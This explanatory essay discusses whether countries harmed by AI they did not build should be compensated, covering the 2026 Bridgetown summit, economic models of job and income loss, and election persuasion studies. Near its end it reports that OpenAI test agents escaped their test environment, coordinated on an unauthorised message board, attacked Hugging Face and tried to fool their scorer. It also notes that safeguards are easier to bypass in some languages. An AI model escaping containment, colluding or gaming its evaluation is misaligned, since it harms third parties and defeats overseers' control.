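# Compensating countries for AI harms they did not cause

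## What the claim for compensation is, and the terms it needs

Cross-border compensation for AI harms is a proposal that countries harmed by artificial intelligence they had no part in building should receive payments from the firms that build it or from those firms' home states. It has no treaty or fund of its own. The prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, endorsed a narrow version on 23 November 2026, at an AI safety summit that Barbados and the United Nations hosted in Bridgetown. Asked whether a frontier AI lab should pay if its AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) hacks a Barbadian bank, she said yes, according to the UN News report that allAfrica (2026) carried.

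The same question also covered whether the Barbadian government should have a "kill switch", a way to cut off access to the lab's models in an emergency. Mottley said yes to that too, and answered this part at greater length, saying that the power to stop the service has to be "a condition of the sale". A customer can demand that condition for the models that a Barbadian ministry or bank buys, but it would not stop an agent that somebody else runs from abroad from breaking into a bank that never bought anything. The demand for payment does cover that case, but Mottley is reported only as saying yes to it, without specifying how much the lab should pay, to whom, or who would make it pay.

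The summit closed with the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which urged governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants also proposed regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that train and run AI models, so that every country could have a basic level of computing power. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked member states to develop a common framework for managing AI risks within a year. The UN News list of the framework's contents includes shared safety measures, testing, transparency, independent oversight of advanced models and help for countries that cannot carry these out alone. Liability and compensation do not appear in that list or in Xinhua's account of the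 call.

This was not a defeat for the idea, because nobody in Bridgetown was bargaining over who pays for what. According to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), the organisers had planned no negotiated outcome, and the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had described the framework beforehand as neither a treaty nor regulation. A prime minister has said yes to the claim, but it has not yet been written into any text.

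### Who builds the systems and who has a say

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few firms build it, mostly in the United States (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google among them) and China. These are the main developer countries, meaning countries where such firms are based. An exposed country, such as Barbados, bears losses or risks from frontier AI but hosts none of its developers. Gill said before the summit that models come from "a couple of geographies", but the risk can travel anywhere.

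The developers do not deny that the risk reaches people who are not their customers. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked the United Nations to regulate AI, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that poorly managed AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole.

Exposed countries have little control over any of this. Many are new to discussions of AI. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, had never taken part in one before. Many also lack the staff and computing power to test a model someone else built, or to respond when something goes wrong. Gill cited World Bank figures of 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones.

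A country's bargaining power also depends on the size of its market. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, told the summit by video that firms should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security before they get access to markets. Eighteen heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders have signed that statement. France has the European Union's consumers behind its demand. Mottley's condition of sale is much the same idea, but her country has only about 280,000 people, and a lab that disliked the condition could choose not to sell there. The off switch that worries other governments is in any case under foreign control. TechCentral's *After Anthropic ban, US battles 'kill switch' backlash* (2026) reports that in July 2026 US diplomats had instructions to rebut the claim that Washington can turn AI models off overnight.

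### Losses through prices and losses through damage

In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit to someone who had no part in the decision or transaction that produced it. There are two kinds, and much of the argument about compensation depends on which kind a given loss is.

Suppose a call centre firm in Bridgetown earns $10 million a year answering calls for a Canadian insurer. An American AI company offers to do the work for $3 million, and the insurer switches. The firm loses the work only because a rival is cheaper. Nobody broke its equipment or lied to its staff. Its loss is a pecuniary externality, which is a loss or gain that reaches others only through changed prices, wages or demand.

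When a country suffers such a loss, others gain the money. The call centre loses $10 million in revenue, the insurer saves $7 million, and the AI company takes in $3 million. Callers still get their answers, and the staff are free to do other work if they can find it. For this reason, economists do not usually treat a pecuniary externality as a market failure. Competition produces such losses all the time, and requiring every successful firm to compensate its losing rivals would stop most of it. This reasoning assumes, among other things, that people who lose their jobs can find others or could have insured themselves. It also adds up gains and losses regardless of where they fall. Here Barbados loses the whole $10 million, while the gains go to Canada and the United States. A government with both the insurer and the call centre within its borders could tax the insurer and retrain the staff,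 but Barbados has only the call centre. Whether anyone therefore owes Barbados something is a moral question that adding up gains and losses cannot settle.

Suppose an AI agent gets into the systems of the bank from the question to Mottley and corrupts its records. The bank spends $4 million restoring them, and for three days its customers cannot pay for anything. This is a technological externality, a loss or gain that reaches others directly rather than through prices, as factory smoke does. "Technological" here has nothing to do with computers. Nobody gains $4 million to offset the bank's loss. And since the price of the AI service did not include the damage, neither the lab nor whoever ran the agent had to take it into account. The case for making someone pay is much easier here, and hardly any economist would dispute it in principle.

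The hacked bank is hypothetical. Joseph (2026), in *AI no immediate threat to financial system, CBB report finds*, reports that financial regulators in Barbados found no measurable evidence that AI now poses a systemic risk to the country's financial system, though they urged closer monitoring. Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators, sounded more worried. IBTimes UK's *FSB Chief Warns G20 That Frontier AI Could Accelerate Cyber Attacks* (2026) reports his warning that frontier AI could speed up cyberattacks and amplify financial risk through the technology providers that many institutions share. The two statements are compatible because the regulators were describing one country's system as it stands, while Bailey was describing what could happen. A single hacked bank also need not be a systemic event.

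Whether a loss is technological or pecuniary depends on how it reaches the victim, whatever the industry. If a cheaper AI-run lender abroad takes the same bank's customers, that loss is pecuniary. If insurers respond to the hack by raising premiums for every bank in the Caribbean, the neighbouring banks suffer a pecuniary loss from an event that caused the first bank a technological one. Those designing a scheme that covers the hack have to decide whether it also covers the higher premiums.

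### Compensation, benefit sharing and aid

Developer countries could give money to exposed ones for at least three reasons, and people who agree on the transfer often have different reasons in mind.

- **Compensation** is a payment that the payer owes because it caused, or is responsible for, the recipient's loss.
- **Benefit sharing** means giving other countries access to AI, the resources to build it or part of its profits, whether or not AI has harmed them.
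- **Aid** is help that a giver provides because the recipient needs it. It presupposes neither a wrong nor a share in anyone's gains.

The hacked bank shows how much these can differ. Under compensation, the lab whose agent did the damage pays the bank for its $4 million loss, plus something for the customers if the rules cover them. If there had been no hack, the lab would pay nothing.

Under benefit sharing, the amount Barbados receives does not depend on the hack or the $4 million. Suppose AI firms together make $10 billion in profit in a year and agree to give away 1 per cent of it, or $100 million. Every profitable firm pays, including those whose agents never hurt anyone. The money goes to whole populations, and Barbados's share depends on how it is divided. The country would receive about $3,400 if every person on Earth got an equal share, or a little over $500,000 if each of the UN's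 193 member states did.

Aid can come from any government or foundation that wants to help, even one in a country with no AI industry. The donor decides how much to give, normally based on need. That works badly for Barbados, which the World Bank classes as a high-income country. A donor that ranks recipients by poverty would send its money elsewhere, leaving the Barbadian bank's $4 million shortfall unfilled.

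Most of what the Bridgetown participants asked for belongs under the second and third headings, as does Guterres's proposal for a $3 billion global fund to build AI capacity in developing countries. According to dig.watch's *Keynote-António Guterres*, he described that sum as less than 1 per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue. This comparison is about what the rich can afford, but a compensation claim would have to begin with an estimate of poor countries' losses.

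The moral argument for benefit sharing does not depend on anyone having been harmed. The AI Pledge for Humanity, which has more than a thousand signers, argues that everyone contributed to AI, because developers trained it on humanity's writing, images and music and built on publicly funded research. Its signers want the gains to fund an unconditional basic income for all. By this reasoning, an American has the same claim as a Barbadian, and a country that has only gained from AI has the same claim as one that has lost half its call centres. Someone who cares mainly about countries exposed to AI harms may find this unsatisfying.

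Whether a payment is called aid or compensation also matters politically. A donor can stop giving aid the next year and admits nothing by giving it, whereas paying compensation concedes responsibility, and the next claimant will cite that concession. Payers will therefore probably prefer to call the payment aid, and claimants to call it a debt. Climate negotiators had the same dispute over their fund for loss and damage (harm that cutting emissions and adapting did not or could not prevent). In Bridgetown, on the day before the AI summit, Guterres stood beside Mottley and deplored the collapse of the COP31 climate talks and called for more climate finance for vulnerable countries, according to a separate allAfrica (2026) report.

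A fund could combine benefit sharing with something like compensation. Firms would pay in a share of their profits, and only countries with losses would receive money. Such a fund might be easier to agree on than a pure version of either. But its income would depend on profits and the claims on it would depend on harm, and there is no reason for the two to match. In a year of low profits and many cyberattacks, the fund would not have enough to pay every claim in full.

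### The parts of a scheme

Whatever its reason, a scheme that pays for losses needs five parts.

1. **A defined loss.** The rules have to state which losses count, over what period, and against what baseline. The bank's repair bill is a fairly clean number. The customers' three days without payments are harder to price.
2. **A causal link, or a substitute for one.** Investigators could trace the break-in to a particular agent, and the agent to a particular lab's model. Where tracing is hopeless, a scheme can make a parametric payment instead, one that falls due when a published measure, such as a country's service exports, crosses a set level.
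3. **A payer.** This could be the lab that trained the model, the customer who set the agent running, the lab's home state, or all labs together through a common fund.
4. **A way to collect.** A court in Bridgetown can order a Californian company to pay. If the company keeps nothing in Barbados, the order needs an American court behind it, or else a contract, a levy or a tax that has already brought in the money.
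5. **A rule for paying out.** Someone has to decide whether the money goes to the bank, its depositors or the government, how much proof each must bring, and whether there is a cap.

The list leaves out carelessness because a compensation scheme doesn't have to require it. Under strict liability, for example, a lab would pay for the harm it caused even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. A claimant would still have to show that the lab caused the harm, though not that it was at fault, and these two requirements are easy to confuse.

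The parts of a scheme also constrain each other. A scheme that does not trace a loss to one lab can hardly charge that loss to one lab, so a scheme with a substitute for cause nearly always has a collective payer too. It then needs a way to divide the bill, perhaps by revenue or computing power.

Mottley said yes to a question that included three items on the list: a loss (a hacked bank), a payer (the lab) and a causal link, since the premise was that everyone knew whose agent it was. It didn't cover how the money would be collected or paid out. In the call centre case, the loss itself is hard to establish. The lost contracts are easy to count, but some of them might have gone to a cheaper centre in Manila the following year even without AI, and a claim for the full $10 million would charge the developer for those too.

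## How AI can cut jobs and income in countries that do not build it

Outsourcing employs about 1.9 million people in the Philippines and contributes 8.2 per cent of the country's GDP, according to SunStar's *AI puts 1.9M IT-BPM jobs at risk* (2026). If clients abroad give that work to AI, the country loses export income, and it has no frontier AI developers whose profits could make up for the loss.

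AI can lower incomes in an exposed country in four ways. The country may sell fewer services abroad, factories may stop needing cheap labour, migrants may lose work abroad and send less money home, and money that used to pay local workers may go to foreign AI firms. These are all pecuniary externalities, meaning losses that reach people through markets, so compensation is harder to justify for them than for a bank's losses from a hack. The evidence is mixed for service exports and thin for the other three.

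### Outsourced services and freelance work

Contact centres accounted for 83 per cent of revenue and 89 per cent of jobs in the Philippine outsourcing industry in 2024, according to AMRO, which monitors East and South-East Asian economies. Language models are good at answering customers' questions, so one would expect the Philippines to be among the first countries to lose jobs and income to AI.

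The Philippine outsourcing workforce has kept growing so far. *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes employment as still expanding in November 2026, though with worries about entry-level openings. *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that overseas call centre employment is rising fast. However, Fortune (2025) reported that about 8 per cent of Philippine outsourcing firms in an industry survey had reduced headcount, probably because of automation. By February 2026 some firms were reporting significant losses, according to SunStar. The head of the industry association told the Inquirer that firms had found other work for the entry-level staff whose jobs AI trials had affected. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the employment figures are consistent with his account.

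The industry's expectations have changed much more than its payroll. In 2022 the association projected $59 billion in revenue and 2.5 million workers by 2028, according to the trade publication Nearshore Americas. In July 2026 it cut those targets to $43.3–50.5 billion and 1.85–2.14 million workers, citing AI and tougher competition from other countries, according to BusinessWorld's *AI, global competition force Philippines’ IT-BPM industry to cut targets* (2026).

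Employment in 2028 will be 360,000 to 650,000 jobs below the 2022 plan. Compared with actual employment in 2025, it will be about 50,000 lower in the worst case and 240,000 higher in the best. A claimant would choose the plan as the baseline, while a payer would choose 2025. Neither comparison isolates the effect of AI, because the association also blamed competition and the 2022 plan may have been too optimistic. Even in the worst case, revenue grows from $40 billion to $43.3 billion while the workforce shrinks, so a payment tied to lost export earnings would never be due.

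The growth rates don't settle the matter either. Employment growth slowed from 8.2 per cent in 2023 to 4.4 per cent in 2025, and revenue growth slowed from 9.2 to 5 per cent, according to Nearshore Americas. If Philippine firms were using AI to answer the same calls with fewer people, revenue should have grown noticeably faster than headcount, but by 2025 the gap was still small. Rival countries may have taken the business, or clients may have automated work that they would otherwise have sent to Manila, and these figures would look the same in either case.

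Researchers have found clearer effects in job advertisements in South Asia. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) draws on postings by about 196,000 firms before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. A comparison of work more and less exposed to generative AI found that the technology reduced postings by 1.6 per cent. The drop was larger at firms with strong foreign connections, which can move or automate tasks more easily than local firms can. Monthly listings fell by about 20 per cent for the white-collar occupations that AI can most easily replace.

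A fall in job listings mostly hurts people who would otherwise have been hired. They have no dismissal letter or lost salary to show as evidence, and many will not know that AI contributed. Such losses are therefore easier to detect in national statistics than to compensate person by person.

Applying the same method to job postings from 84 economies between 2021 and 2025, the World Bank found strong displacement after ChatGPT's release in high-income countries, and small, statistically insignificant effects elsewhere. The bank warns that its data do not fully represent poorer countries. Even a small loss can matter a lot in a country with few other good jobs. In Kenya, finance, professional services and information technology provided only 2 per cent of jobs between 2006 and 2019 but 19 per cent of growth. Egypt, Jordan and Morocco have set themselves up as regional centres for service exports,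 and youth unemployment exceeds 25 per cent in some countries in the region.

Studies of offshoring disagree. According to the World Bank's review, Stapleton and O'Kane (2021) found that AI increased the offshoring of services to developing countries by raising productivity, while Bastos and Nayyar (2026) found no measurable effect. The review also cites Betai and Chen (2026), who found that AI displaced services that clients outsource through online platforms. Freelancers are probably the easiest of these service workers to replace, because a client can switch to AI for a single project without closing an office or breaking a long contract.

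The Remote Labor Index measures how much of this freelance work AI can now do. Mazeika and colleagues, who introduced it in October 2025, gave AI agents real paid freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for its Claude Fable 5.2 model. Freelancers' loss of income need not match this score, because clients also care about price, trust and how much checking the work needs. But the rise since 2025 means that most of the employment data above come from a time when AI could do far less of the job, so the absence of large losses up to 2025 is weak evidence about 2027.

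### Cheap factory labour and the terms of trade

A country can lose income even if its exporters keep all their customers, because those customers may pay less. Economists track this with the terms of trade, the price of a country's exports relative to the price of its imports. If a country sells shirts and buys wheat, and the price of shirts halves, it has to sell twice as many shirts to buy the same amount of wheat.

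Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, showed how labour-saving technology could do this to a whole country. Their model has a poor country that owns nothing except labour. Its workers make simple goods, one unit of goods per unit of labour, and export all of them in exchange for consumption goods. Rich countries combine those goods with capital (K), which includes machines and the skills of educated workers. Markets are competitive. World output (Y) depends on capital and on the world's total supply of basic labour (L):

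Y = K^α × L^(1−α)

The exponent α is the share of world income that goes to capital, and labour gets the rest, so the world wage is (1 − α) × Y/L. This wage is also the poor country's terms of trade, because the country exports only labour, in the form of goods.

The model represents AI as a rise in α, as capital takes over tasks that labour used to do. This increases world output, which pushes the wage up, but reduces labour's share of that output, which pushes the wage down. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 3 units of capital per unit of labour and α rises from 0.4 to 0.5. Output per unit of labour rises from 1.55 to 1.73, or about 12 per cent, while the wage falls from 0.93 to 0.87, or about 7 per cent. The poor country becomes poorer in absolute terms even though world output has grown and no one in the country has done anything differently.

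The result depends on how much capital the world has. Firms adopt the new technology only if capital per unit of labour is above 1, and for a small change in α the wage falls only if this ratio is below e^(1/(1−α)), which is about 5.3 when α is 0.4. With 10 units of capital per unit of labour, the same change in α would raise the wage by about 5 per cent, because labour would be so scarce that using less of it would benefit everyone. These ratios are in the model's own units, so real-world data can't be compared directly with them to tell whether wages would fall. The model shows that the loss is possible but gives little idea of how likely it is.

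Owning capital protects a country. If the world has 3 units of capital per unit of labour, a country loses only if it owns less than roughly a quarter of the world average capital per worker. Korinek and Stiglitz think China has changed enough to be among the winners. They apply the same reasoning to raw materials, arguing that AI that helps the world use less oil can impoverish a country that exports oil and imports food.

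In the long run, higher returns to capital lead people to accumulate more of it, which can push wages back up. If capital and labour are the only inputs and the long-run interest rate does not change, workers end up better off than before. But if land, natural resources or skilled labour are also scarce, the people who supply them can take more than the whole gain, leaving unskilled workers permanently worse off. Even if wages would eventually recover, people near subsistence cannot wait for the world's capital stock to adjust.

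The model measures wages in consumption goods, so they already include the benefit of cheaper imports. But it leaves out the possibility that the poor country uses AI itself. Workers there produce one unit of goods per unit of labour both before and after the innovation, whereas a real garment maker might use AI to design better shirts or find new buyers. The gains in the model are still large enough that every country would be better off if the winners paid the losers. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that no system of global governance exists to make such transfers, and that governments care mainly about their own citizens.

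Factories show little sign of this loss yet. Manufacturing jobs are among the least exposed to today's AI, and the World Bank expects only modest effects in countries such as Ethiopia and Viet Nam. AI has brought some factories more orders. Goods that go into AI, such as chips, electronics and data centre equipment, grew from about 13 per cent of world trade in 2023 to nearly 17 per cent by the end of 2025. Low- and middle-income countries, led by China, Mexico, Malaysia, Viet Nam and Thailand, supply about a third of these exports by value.

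In the World Bank's scenario of advanced progress, better robots allow AI to spread to routine manual work, and three-quarters of occupations become exposed by 2035. More than half of employment in low- and middle-income countries would then be in exposed occupations, compared with about a quarter under moderate progress. The countries with most to lose may be those that have not yet industrialised and were hoping to escape poverty through factory exports, as East Asian countries did. They would lose income they had hoped to earn in the future, so it is hard to see what baseline a compensation claim could use.

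### Exposure, and the money migrants send home

Most international comparisons of AI and jobs use a measure called exposure, which estimates how much working time current AI could save in a given job. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) calculates exposure for 141 countries, starting from scores by researchers at the International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency. Those researchers took a Polish catalogue of 29,753 tasks, asked 1,640 workers how far technology could automate a sample of them, had experts review the answers, and trained a model to score the other tasks.

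Murugan and colleagues averaged these scores within 40 occupational groups. A country's exposure is the average of its workers' scores, with each worker given the score of their group. For example, a country with 80 farmers who score 0.15 and 20 clerks who score 0.6 would have an exposure of 0.24. Actual exposure ranges from 0.14 in Burundi to 0.37 in Luxembourg. The United States scores 0.323, Barbados 0.286, the Philippines 0.252, India 0.217 and Kenya 0.199. Rich countries score higher mainly because more of their people work in offices.

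Exposure scores do not measure lost jobs. Murugan and colleagues cite a study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond in which an AI assistant helped call centre staff resolve 15 per cent more issues per hour. A call centre with that assistant can keep all its staff and handle 15 per cent more calls, or handle the same number of calls with about 13 per cent fewer people. Its exposure score is the same either way. What happens to the jobs depends on whether cheaper calls bring in more customers. The scores do predict how much people in a country use Claude and ChatGPT, but income and the share of office workers together predict it about as well. Fortune reported an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could put 14 per cent of the Philippine workforce at risk, but that too is an estimate of what could happen. If developers had to pay compensation based on figures like these, they would be paying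 for jobs that still exist.

A country with a low average score can also have a large risk concentrated in part of its workforce. India's score is low because only 14 per cent of its workers have office or professional jobs, but that is still a great many people, including those who serve foreign clients.

Murugan and colleagues then add remittances, the money that migrants send home, which most earlier work ignored. If Tajik families live partly on wages from Russia, anything that lowers Russian wages lowers their income too. Tajikistan received $6.8 billion in remittances in 2024, equal to 47.9 per cent of its GDP. Russia accounted for 79 per cent of the inflows in 2021, the latest year with country-by-country data. Tajikistan's own exposure is only 0.222, but including remittances raises it to 0.300. Exposure rises in 18 of the 19 countries where remittances exceed 10 per cent of GDP.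 Honduras, Guatemala and El Salvador show the same pattern, with remittances worth about a quarter of GDP, most of them from the United States.

The result of 18 out of 19 is not very surprising, because migrants mostly go from poorer countries to richer ones, which have higher exposure, so adding the host country's score will nearly always raise the total. The size of the rise is also debatable. Tajikistan's adjusted score of 0.300 is almost the same as Russia's own score of 0.298, but remittances make up only about a third of Tajikistan's total income (GDP plus remittances). Weighting Tajikistan's own score and Russia's by their shares of that income gives roughly 0.25.

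A bigger problem is that the calculation treats migrants as average workers in the host country. It scores a Tajik bricklayer in Moscow as if he had the average Russian's job, which includes a good deal of office work. If migrants mostly do manual jobs, their remittances are safer than the adjusted scores suggest, at least until robots can do those jobs. AI could even raise demand for their labour if it makes the rest of the economy richer. These countries do depend on foreign labour markets, and governments should watch that dependence, but nobody has yet shown that AI has reduced remittances to any of them.

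### Payments that go to foreign AI firms

Suppose a locally owned bank in Nairobi replaces clerks who earn a total of $1 million a year with an American AI service that costs $300,000 a year. The clerks' wages used to stay in Kenya, where they paid tax on them and spent most of the rest. Now $300,000 leaves the country every year, while the other $700,000 stays as profit for the bank or lower charges for its customers. Kenya's total income rises if the clerks can earn more than $300,000 a year in other jobs.

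In the Barbadian call centre's case, both the work and the savings went abroad. Here most of the savings stay in the country, and its problem is largely how to share them. A foreign-owned bank in Nairobi would fall between these two cases, since its owners could take their share of the $700,000 out of Kenya.

The Kenyan treasury can lose revenue even when the country as a whole gains. It no longer collects income tax from the clerks, and it recovers that money only if it taxes the bank's higher profit effectively. It may collect nothing from the AI firm's profit unless Kenya finds a way to tax foreign AI firms.

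Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) model this channel formally in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*. The AI income that a country's residents receive equals the total income from AI multiplied by the share of AI they own. If foreigners own all of it, residents receive no income from AI, however much it adds to output. Foreign ownership matters little while AI earns a small part of national income, but it would matter a great deal in the future that Growiec and colleagues mainly study, when AI could do every essential task and wages would no longer be people's main source of income.

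Their model does not estimate how much money is leaving today, but they suggest that AI firms currently charge low prices to grow quickly. If so, the $300,000 is an introductory price, and it could rise once the bank has laid off its clerks and has few suppliers to choose from. Korinek and Stiglitz expect AI to favour a small number of dominant firms in a few powerful countries, which would make such increases easier.

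### What exposed countries gain

Rich countries have a larger share of their jobs at risk from AI than poorer ones, which complicates the case for compensation. Generative AI could automate 14.2 per cent of existing jobs in high-income countries and 4.5 per cent in low- and middle-income ones, according to the World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026). The potential benefits are more evenly spread, as AI could make 18.7 per cent of jobs in high-income countries and 16.2 per cent in low- and middle-income ones meaningfully more productive.

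This argument is a good response to the general claim that AI will hurt poor countries. It is weaker against a particular exposed country's claim for compensation, partly because some high-income countries do not develop AI. Barbados is one, and so is Luxembourg, which has the highest exposure score of the 141 countries. The United States also has many jobs at risk, but it can tax the firms that gain.

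Countries that export services can lose jobs to AI even if they are slow to adopt it themselves. The World Bank attributes the smaller job losses in poorer countries partly to their slow adoption of AI. By April 2025, nearly 25 per cent of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, compared with 4.7 per cent in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7 per cent in low-income ones. Slow adoption may protect a clerk in a Manila government office, but it does not protect a call centre agent in the same city, because a client in Chicago decides whether to automate that job.

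Cheap AI also has benefits, and some of the best evidence for them comes from poor countries. The World Bank reports that Rori, a mathematics tutor that works by text message and costs about $5 per student, raised scores by roughly a year's worth of learning in a randomised trial in Ghana. In Kenya, mothers who could send health questions to an AI service learned more and sought care more often. Lenders in several countries use AI to assess people with no credit history. Better translation could also help firms in poor countries sell services abroad, which would offset some of the business they lose.

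These gains are uneven. An AI business adviser in Kenya improved results for owners who were already doing well but worsened them for those who were struggling, because they tended to follow generic advice that did not suit their businesses. The World Bank expects the gap between countries to widen. In its most optimistic scenario, AI raises potential growth during the 2020s from 4.1 to 4.9 per cent a year in emerging and developing economies, and from 1.2 to 3.6 per cent in advanced ones.

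Falling behind in this way would be a reason for benefit sharing but a poor basis for compensation, because a country that grows by 4.9 per cent instead of 4.1 has not lost anything, even if others have gained more.

### An illustrative calculation of net loss

In an example with invented numbers, a country has a GDP of $100 billion and earns 8 per cent of it, or $8 billion, from service exports, which is close to the Philippine share. If it loses 30 per cent of those exports to AI, the gross loss is $2.4 billion, or 2.4 per cent of GDP. As a rough check on the 30 per cent, the Philippine industry's worst case for 2028 is 27 per cent below its old revenue target. That figure is a shortfall against a plan, however, and AI is only one of the causes.

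Some of the people who lose their jobs will find others, usually at lower pay. Suppose that 60 per cent do, earning 70 per cent as much as before, and, for simplicity, that the firms' lost profits recover at the same rate. The country then gets back 0.6 × 0.7 × $2.4 billion, or about $1 billion. Suppose also that cheap AI services save its other firms, households and public offices $0.5 billion a year, net of what they pay for them. The net loss is about $0.9 billion, or 0.9 per cent of GDP.

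The assumptions matter so much that it is worth trying others.

| | Bad case | Middle case | Good case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross loss | $2.4bn | $2.4bn | $2.4bn |
| Workers who find new jobs | 30% | 60% | 80% |
| New pay as a share of old pay | 60% | 70% | 90% |
| Income recovered | $0.4bn | $1.0bn | $1.7bn |
| Savings from cheaper AI services | $0.2bn | $0.5bn | $1.0bn |
| Net result | Loss of $1.8bn | Loss of $0.9bn | Gain of $0.3bn |

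The loss of exports is the same in all three cases, but the overall effect ranges from a loss of 1.8 per cent of GDP to a small gain. Few people will have found new work in the first year, so even the good case probably starts with a loss. The calculation leaves out lost income for the cafés and landlords that depended on the outsourcing workers, which would make the loss larger. It also leaves out any fall in the exchange rate that helped other exporters, which would make the loss smaller.

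It is debatable whether the savings should be subtracted from the loss. The people who save money and the people who lose their jobs are mostly different people. Even in the good case, where the country is $0.3 billion better off, a fifth of the displaced workers still have no job. A developer would argue for subtracting the savings because its technology caused both the savings and the loss.

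## How misinformation, cyberattacks and accident risks cross borders

AI can also harm people abroad directly, by deceiving them, breaking into their computers or putting them in danger. These harms are technological externalities, so the argument that nobody owes compensation for winning customers does not apply. It is hard to find out how large a loss was and whose decision led to it, because several other people usually act between a developer's decision and the loss.

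### Misinformation

A developer decides how readily its model will write political falsehoods and in which languages to test this. A campaign, a foreign government or a prankster then uses the model to produce something false. A social media platform spreads it, the local authorities correct it quickly or slowly, and voters decide whether to believe it. The developer may never hear about the later steps.

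AI can change political opinions in experiments. Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, randomly assigned people to chat with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in an election. About 2,300 Americans took part before the 2024 presidential election. A model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by about 10 points.

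*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports larger experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, 19 models and 707 political issues. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27 per cent more so. Both tended to make the models less accurate. This complicates any claim against the original developer, since someone who later adapts or instructs a model can make it more persuasive and less accurate.

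The participants in these studies had agreed to talk to a chatbot about politics, which most voters would not bother to do. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) allowed for this in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies*. In two survey experiments with 10,417 people, chatbots were about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements among people exposed to them. Chatbots cost an estimated $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning, but were much harder to scale up. If 2 per cent of a million voters talk to a partisan chatbot and it changes the votes of 5 per cent of them, it changes 1,000 votes, which would matter only in a very close election.

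Evidence from real elections is weaker still. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 cases of AI use in elections worldwide in 2024 and found that half involved no intent to deceive, and that people could have made the deceptive content cheaply without AI. The International AI Safety Report, published by an international group of experts in February 2026, described real-world use of AI for manipulation as documented but not widespread. In July 2026, the UN's scientific panel on AI found that people already use AI to generate misinformation, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UN panel warns AI could cause catastrophic harm to science*, but this doesn't show that the misinformation changed votes. Models have improved a great deal since the 2024 elections, so the small effects then are only weak evidence about future elections.

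A court that blames AI for harm may still be unable to say how much of the harm AI caused. In December 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the country's presidential election, citing the opaque use of digital technologies and AI among other irregularities. Romania had to hold the election again, at a cost that is easy to count. But the case rested largely on coordinated accounts and paid influencers on TikTok, so an AI developer could reasonably object to paying for the whole rerun.

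False statements are easier to deal with when they hurt an identifiable person. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely implicated him in a foreign bribery scandal. The victim, the statement and the model were all known, although the claim never went ahead. The paper also imagines a South-East Asian firm that builds a medical chatbot on an American company's freely available model. If the chatbot gives patients wrong information, the local firm's liability is fairly clear, but the American company's is unsettled.

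### Models that are less safe in some languages

AI products may be less safe for people who speak less common languages. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, which the UN's scientific panel published in November 2026, found large gaps in performance in many underrepresented languages. It also found that people can get round safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data. The affected languages include African languages and Caribbean creoles, according to a UN News report carried by allAfrica. The International AI Safety Report also found that performance declines in unfamiliar languages and cultural contexts, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

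A patient who asks an AI model a health question in a creole may get a worse answer than one who asks in English. A fraudster may also get help in that language that the model would refuse to give in English, and use it to cheat people who have never used the model.

The developer's part in this harm is easier to identify than its part in an election rumour, because it chose which languages to test and released the model anyway. A country can measure the gap in refusals between languages by putting the same requests to a model in English and in the local language, and the panel recommends that native speakers help write such tests. If a model in a hypothetical test refuses 95 of 100 dangerous requests in English and 70 in the local language, the gap is 25 requests. The test measures a defect, but a claimant would still have to show that the defect led to a particular fraud or injury.

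Responsibility sometimes falls on the buyer as well as the developer. A ministry that buys a health chatbot without ever testing it in its patients' language has also made a poor decision. But the lab selling the model could run such tests at modest cost, while many small countries could not.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Unlike Mottley's hacked bank, this was a real loss to a third party. Hugging Face has French founders and headquarters in New York, so it is not a victim in an exposed country, but the agents could just as well have reached a company in one.

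OpenAI was running the agents through a cybersecurity test, without the full safeguards of its public products, when they got out of the test environment and reached the internet. The attack began around 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Most were trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

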